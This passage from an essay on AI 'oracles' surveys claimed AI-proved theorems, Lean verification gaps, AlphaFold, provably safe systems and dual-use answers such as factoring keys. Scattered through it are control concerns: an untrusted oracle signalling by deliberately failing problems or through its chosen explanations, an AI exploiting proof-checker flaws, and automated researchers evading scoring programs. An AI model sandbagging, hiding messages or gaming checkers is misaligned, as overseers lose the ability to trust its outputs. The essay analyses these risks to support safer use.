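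The test resembles the last design in the dialogue. People state each conjecture in Lean, and the model must return a formal proof or disproof, which a separate program checks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the model and the checker run in separate containers without network access, and the model can consult a stored library of 476,000 papers. It gets one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

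One of the problems is to find the fewest colours needed to paint a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the test includes a separate conjecture for each number. An oracle that settled the question could therefore give the answer in about 1.6 bits.

Of the five models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), in a run that cost at most $20,400 (68 × $300). By 29 October, people and machines had solved 17 in total. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

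### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the results it thought significant into 372 families, or about nine for every hundred problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service at the time.

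Some of the results have been checked more thoroughly than others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on that one. It also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof.

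*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) points out that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. This is weaker evidence for the value of formal proof than it seems, because the three share one error and so count as one case, and 58% of the main results had no formal proof anyway. The wider record is more persuasive. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote on 20 November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, while several without one had been retracted.

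Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, so that readers can judge the successes against them. An untrusted oracle could send a message by pretending to fail at some problems, and people would need the full list to look for a pattern.

People may also have given up some control over the questions. Certain problems in the release were very specialised or ran against expert opinion. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond to *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model was proposing theorems as well as proving them, which is the step Bob refused to trust.

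#### The results of November

Larger claims followed within weeks. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that models made by Anthropic, another AI company, had proved a general form of the Riemann hypothesis. The formal proof has 17.4 million lines. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days, so for now people have to rely on the checker. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws to prove something false, but he sees no sign that this has happened and is betting that the proof will stand.

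Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of the 1979 conjecture that VP differs from VNP. Roughly, this means that certain algebraic formulas take far more additions and multiplications to evaluate than others that look almost the same. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, according to the Czech site Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

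In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) compares the two proofs. Anthropic's shows that the number of operations grows at least as fast as a constant raised to the power (log n)^(4/3), while OpenAI's proves the same with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds settle the conjecture, but Anthropic's is stronger. Even when two machines agree on a fixed fact, what else mathematicians learn depends on which proof they receive.

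### A correct theorem and an unchecked explanation

Mathematicians want an argument they can read, and the checker reads something else. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They took a true statement, that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1, and wrote a false proof of it. The false proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is really 1. When they asked a chatbot to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The formal proof was sound, but it said nothing about the argument that the chatbot was supposed to be translating.

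Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down. One estimate needs control of four extra derivatives (successive rates of change) in the written paper but five in the Lean version. Elsewhere the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code can't be used to confirm the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks that the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

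For an oracle, this gap would reopen the choice channel. Suppose people check the formal proof, rewrite it in a standard form and then read the machine's English explanation of it. The check covers the theorem, but the machine can still choose what the explanation says. To close the gap, people would have to read only the formal proof, or write the explanation themselves.

Neither is easy with text like this. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown one of the October manuscripts straight into the bin. Such manuscripts can still be worth reading. On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof about the speed of matrix multiplication, which combines two square tables of numbers into a third. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and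 Ryan Williams were reading the proof when they noticed a second theorem among its intermediate steps, which OpenAI had not mentioned. If the theorem is correct, it shows that a general circuit for finding duplicates in a list must grow faster than the list, a kind of result that researchers had sought since the early 1970s. The Lean code doesn't fully cover the theorem, and it was still unconfirmed in early December.

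### What the new theorems change in practice

The matrix result also shows that a theorem can be far from practical use. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two tables with n rows and n columns. In October, OpenAI claimed a method whose number of steps grows roughly as n^2.25, and in November it claimed that no method can do better. For n = 10,000, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion.

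But the formulas leave out a constant factor. If the new method needed a million times as many steps as n^2.25, it would beat the school method only when n^0.75 exceeded a million, which means for tables with more than 100 million rows. At eight bytes per number, one such table would fill 80 million gigabytes. The Russian article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) notes that the November result does not speed up any actual computation, and that its Lean proof covers only circuits that never divide. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* also mentions the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun's rival claim that the true exponent is 2.

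Other results are similar. In October, both companies claimed to have refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain logical puzzles. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's method beats trying every combination only on puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. An AI also proved a conjecture about quantum computers that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis and had hoped for years to see proved. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the proof rules out a kind of speed-up that most experts already didn't believe in, and won't change how anyone builds quantum computers.

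Even within mathematics, the final proof may add less than the effort suggests. OpenAI's October release included a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which Aaronson thinks already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory. These results are only weeks old, and pure mathematics has often found uses decades later. So far, though, they support half of Bob's argument. Proving exact conjectures has not given anyone a way to prevent a catastrophe, although he underestimated how many were waiting for a proof.

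### Protein structures

Protein structure prediction has a longer record of practical value. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures in the CASP test about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. By 2022 the company and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand for every structure that laboratories had measured. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for this work and to David Baker for designing new proteins.

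Jiankun Lyu and colleagues searched large libraries of molecules for ones that would bind to two human receptors. Some searches used the receptor shapes that AlphaFold predicted, and others used shapes measured by experiment. The team then tested hundreds of the chosen molecules in the laboratory and found that the two kinds of search had picked working molecules at similar rates. For these receptors, AlphaFold's free predictions were about as useful in the search as expensive measurements.

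The Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, found that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. Part of that difference may be due to productive laboratories adopting new tools first. Still, the finding suggests that the predictions have helped scientists do experiments, as well as making some unnecessary.

AlphaFold's predictions have not made experiments unnecessary. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared them with crystallographic maps made without using the predictions. Many matched closely, but some predictions made with very high confidence had parts in the wrong place. AlphaFold 2 also gives a single shape for a protein that may have several, and it leaves out the small molecules that often hold a protein in its working shape.

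A correct shape is also only an early step towards a medicine. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including one year to find the shape of its target. Even instant, perfectly accurate predictions would still leave nine years of work. That work includes clinical trials, in which about nine in ten candidates fail, often because blocking the target harms patients or doesn't help them.

AlphaFold is nevertheless good evidence that questions with fixed answers can be useful and fairly safe to ask. It models proteins, not the people who use it, so it has no obvious way to steer them. Biologists also didn't need to find a new way to specify the task, because they had spent half a century filling a public archive with measured structures. Few other sciences have an archive that large to train a model on.

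### What a proof about an AI system would have to state

Neither new theorems nor protein structures bear directly on AI safety. A proof that an AI system is safe would, and the most ambitious plan for using mathematical oracles asks for exactly that. Such a proof would have to establish something of the form

for every x in A, M(S, x) is in G

Here S is the exact program that will run. A is the set of inputs and starting conditions people are willing to assume. M is a mathematical model of what happens when S acts, and G is the set of outcomes people count as safe. The oracle can supply the proof, but somebody has to write down A, M and G.

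This is possible for a simple machine. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows by 1 metre per second every second when it brakes. It covers 0.4 metres before braking and 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres while braking, so it needs 2.4 metres to stop. If its program brakes whenever it detects an obstacle 2.5 metres ahead, a formal proof can establish that it never hits a stationary obstacle it detects in time.

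Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people should extend this method to the most powerful AI. They argued that even a machine nobody trusts can be allowed to write both a program and the proof that the program meets its requirements, because people can check a proof no matter what produced it. No machine, however intelligent, can prove a false statement from sound axioms.

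They expected AI to make the method practical. A neural network would first learn a task, and other AI tools would extract what it had learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program that people could verify. They also wanted computer chips that would run only programs with a valid proof.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed a related programme, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million as part of its wider work on mathematics for safe AI. The aim was to build a "gatekeeper" for uses such as balancing an electricity grid. Experts would write a mathematical model of the grid and a list of states to avoid. An AI would then propose a controller and a proof that the chance of reaching any of those states stays below an agreed limit. People would install the controller only if the proof passed. This suits an oracle well because people would ask it for something they could check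 and would never have to take its advice.

The usual objection is that the proof covers only the model and the specification. If the warehouse floor is wet and the robot slows half as fast, it needs 4.4 metres to stop and will hit the obstacle, even though the proof is correct. The proof also doesn't cover stairs, or a load that falls off when the robot brakes, unless somebody included them in G. Andrew Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), where he doubted that people could obtain strong guarantees about how AI behaves in the physical world rather than in rough approximations of it.

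The objection is weaker for a grid than for a chatbot, because engineers know the grid's physics well. A proof that a chatbot's answers cause no harm would need a model M that describes what millions of readers do with them. Whether the proof exists would still be a fixed fact, but M would be a forecast of human behaviour, which people can get wrong even if the oracle does nothing to mislead them.

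Proofs about smaller parts avoid most of this difficulty. People can state exactly what it means for a container to have no network access, for a log to record every message or for a checker to accept only valid proofs. An oracle that proved such statements would strengthen the equipment used to confine and grade an advanced AI, though it would not make the AI itself safe. This seems to be the most useful safety work an oracle could do today with verdicts alone.

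#### Results from experiments

Other AI safety research proceeds before its terms are defined. In August 2026, Anthropic described automated alignment researchers, AI systems that do research on alignment. Their empirical results showed how well a technique worked in the tests but didn't prove that it must always work.

A frozen model's score on a fixed set of 1,000 questions is a fixed target. But a score of 950 only describes how the model did on those questions, and people want to know how it will behave on others. They also have to check that the automated researchers didn't find a way around the scoring program, which METR has found in tests that current models sometimes do. Such scores still let people work on properties such as honesty that they can recognise in examples but can't yet define.

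### Forecasts of human work

Armstrong's contest for good oracle questions is another measure of what people find useful. It covered counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles. In 2020, Armstrong announced that the researcher Wei Dai had won the $350 prize for the best questions to a counterfactual oracle. No winning idea was a theorem, and the best ones asked the oracle to predict what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves.

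Suppose a team needs a year to write a report, and the oracle's answer is erased for one question in a hundred. When an answer is erased, the team writes the report, and the automatic system compares it with the oracle's prediction. People read the other 99 predictions at once. If the predictions are good, a hundred reports take one year of the team's time instead of a hundred.

This gets around the obstacle Bob saw. Nobody has to define an aligned AI, or even know which theorem would help, because the question relies on the judgement of the people whose work the oracle predicts. However, the target is not fixed, because what the team writes depends on what it has read. Only the erasures prevent the oracle's answer from influencing the report it predicts. A report can also be worded in many ways, and no proof checker can confirm that it is right. Armstrong judged the entries as ideas, and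 nobody tested them on a working oracle. But a strict rule of fixed targets would exclude the most promising questions his entrants thought of.

### True answers that give people dangerous means

Some questions that the rule allows have answers that people could misuse. The most widely used kind of public key contains a very large number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages that the key protects. The primes are fixed, a computer can check them with one multiplication, and listing them in order of size leaves only one correct answer. A request for the primes therefore passes every test that protects people from the oracle, but those tests do not stop the person asking from misusing the answer.

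Two similar searches are for an input that lets a stranger take control of a program and for a protein that binds tightly to a particular human receptor. Anyone can check the input by running the program on it, but checking the protein takes a laboratory. The protein might be a medicine or a poison, depending on the receptor and on what the designer wants.

Christiano warned that even a typical correct solution may be harmful. His example was a cure for cancer, where people can hope that most correct solutions are harmless. The warning applies more strongly to attacks on a program, where every correct solution is dangerous because it counts as correct only if the attack works.

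Limiting the oracle to yes-or-no verdicts helps somewhat, and it favours defenders. A company checking its program for a certain kind of fault needs only a checked "no", while an attacker who learns only that a fault exists still has to find it. But people who can ask unlimited questions can recover the object itself, by the same method that Christiano proposed for proofs. If each secret prime is about a thousand bits long, they can get the smaller one by asking for one bit at a time, in about a thousand questions. The protection therefore depends on who may ask questions and how many they may ask.

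Official assessments treat these dangers as practical. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the time between the announcement of a software fault and the first attacks on it had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which a panel of experts wrote for governments, found that few AI tools for biology had any safeguards against misuse.

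AI models have already produced such results. In the summer of 2026, Willison (2026) described how Anthropic had used its models to find weaknesses in cryptography for about $100,000. On 25 November, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he was virtually certain AI companies were holding back one or more major results on breaking codes, based on several sources he considers reliable. He was much less sure what the results were, and no company has confirmed them.

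### Who would gain first

The effort that remains after the oracle has answered is a fair guide to how much strategic difference the answer makes.

| What people ask for | What remains to be done | Who gains first |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of an open conjecture | Understand the proof and find a use for it | Mathematicians |
| Shape of a protein | Find a drug, then test it on patients | Laboratories and drug companies |
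| Proof that software has no fault of a stated kind | Write an exact specification | Owners of important software |
| Proof that an AI system is safe | Define safety and model the world | Nobody yet |
| Fault in software or a secret key | Almost nothing | Whoever controls the oracle |

The questions in the last row have the most immediate strategic effect and require the least understanding from the people who ask them. A government that could read its rivals' messages or switch off their power stations would have a large advantage, which it could use long before anyone had turned a new theorem into a technology. This still wouldn't be a pivotal use in Yudkowsky's sense, because it wouldn't by itself stop other people from building dangerous AI. It could help a government detect and disrupt such projects, or it could intensify the race to build them.

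The companies that train the models would gain before any government unless the law or a contract gave officials early access. The answers are cheap. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had spent less than $2,000 on each of ten mathematical advances, though Willison noted that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent as much on and failed to solve. But others don't have the model. OpenAI's October manuscripts came from one that outsiders couldn't use, and the company is withholding a 1,147-page proof about the foundations of particle physics while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Withholding that proof harms nobody, but a company could also withhold a method of breaking codes.

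Disclosing such a method would also be difficult. Publishing it would give it to every attacker at once, and warning only the owners of the affected systems would still mean telling thousands of people. Replacing a cipher takes years. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has given organisations until 2035 to finish moving to ciphers that should withstand quantum computers. Even after a cipher is replaced, an attacker who had stored old messages could still read them.
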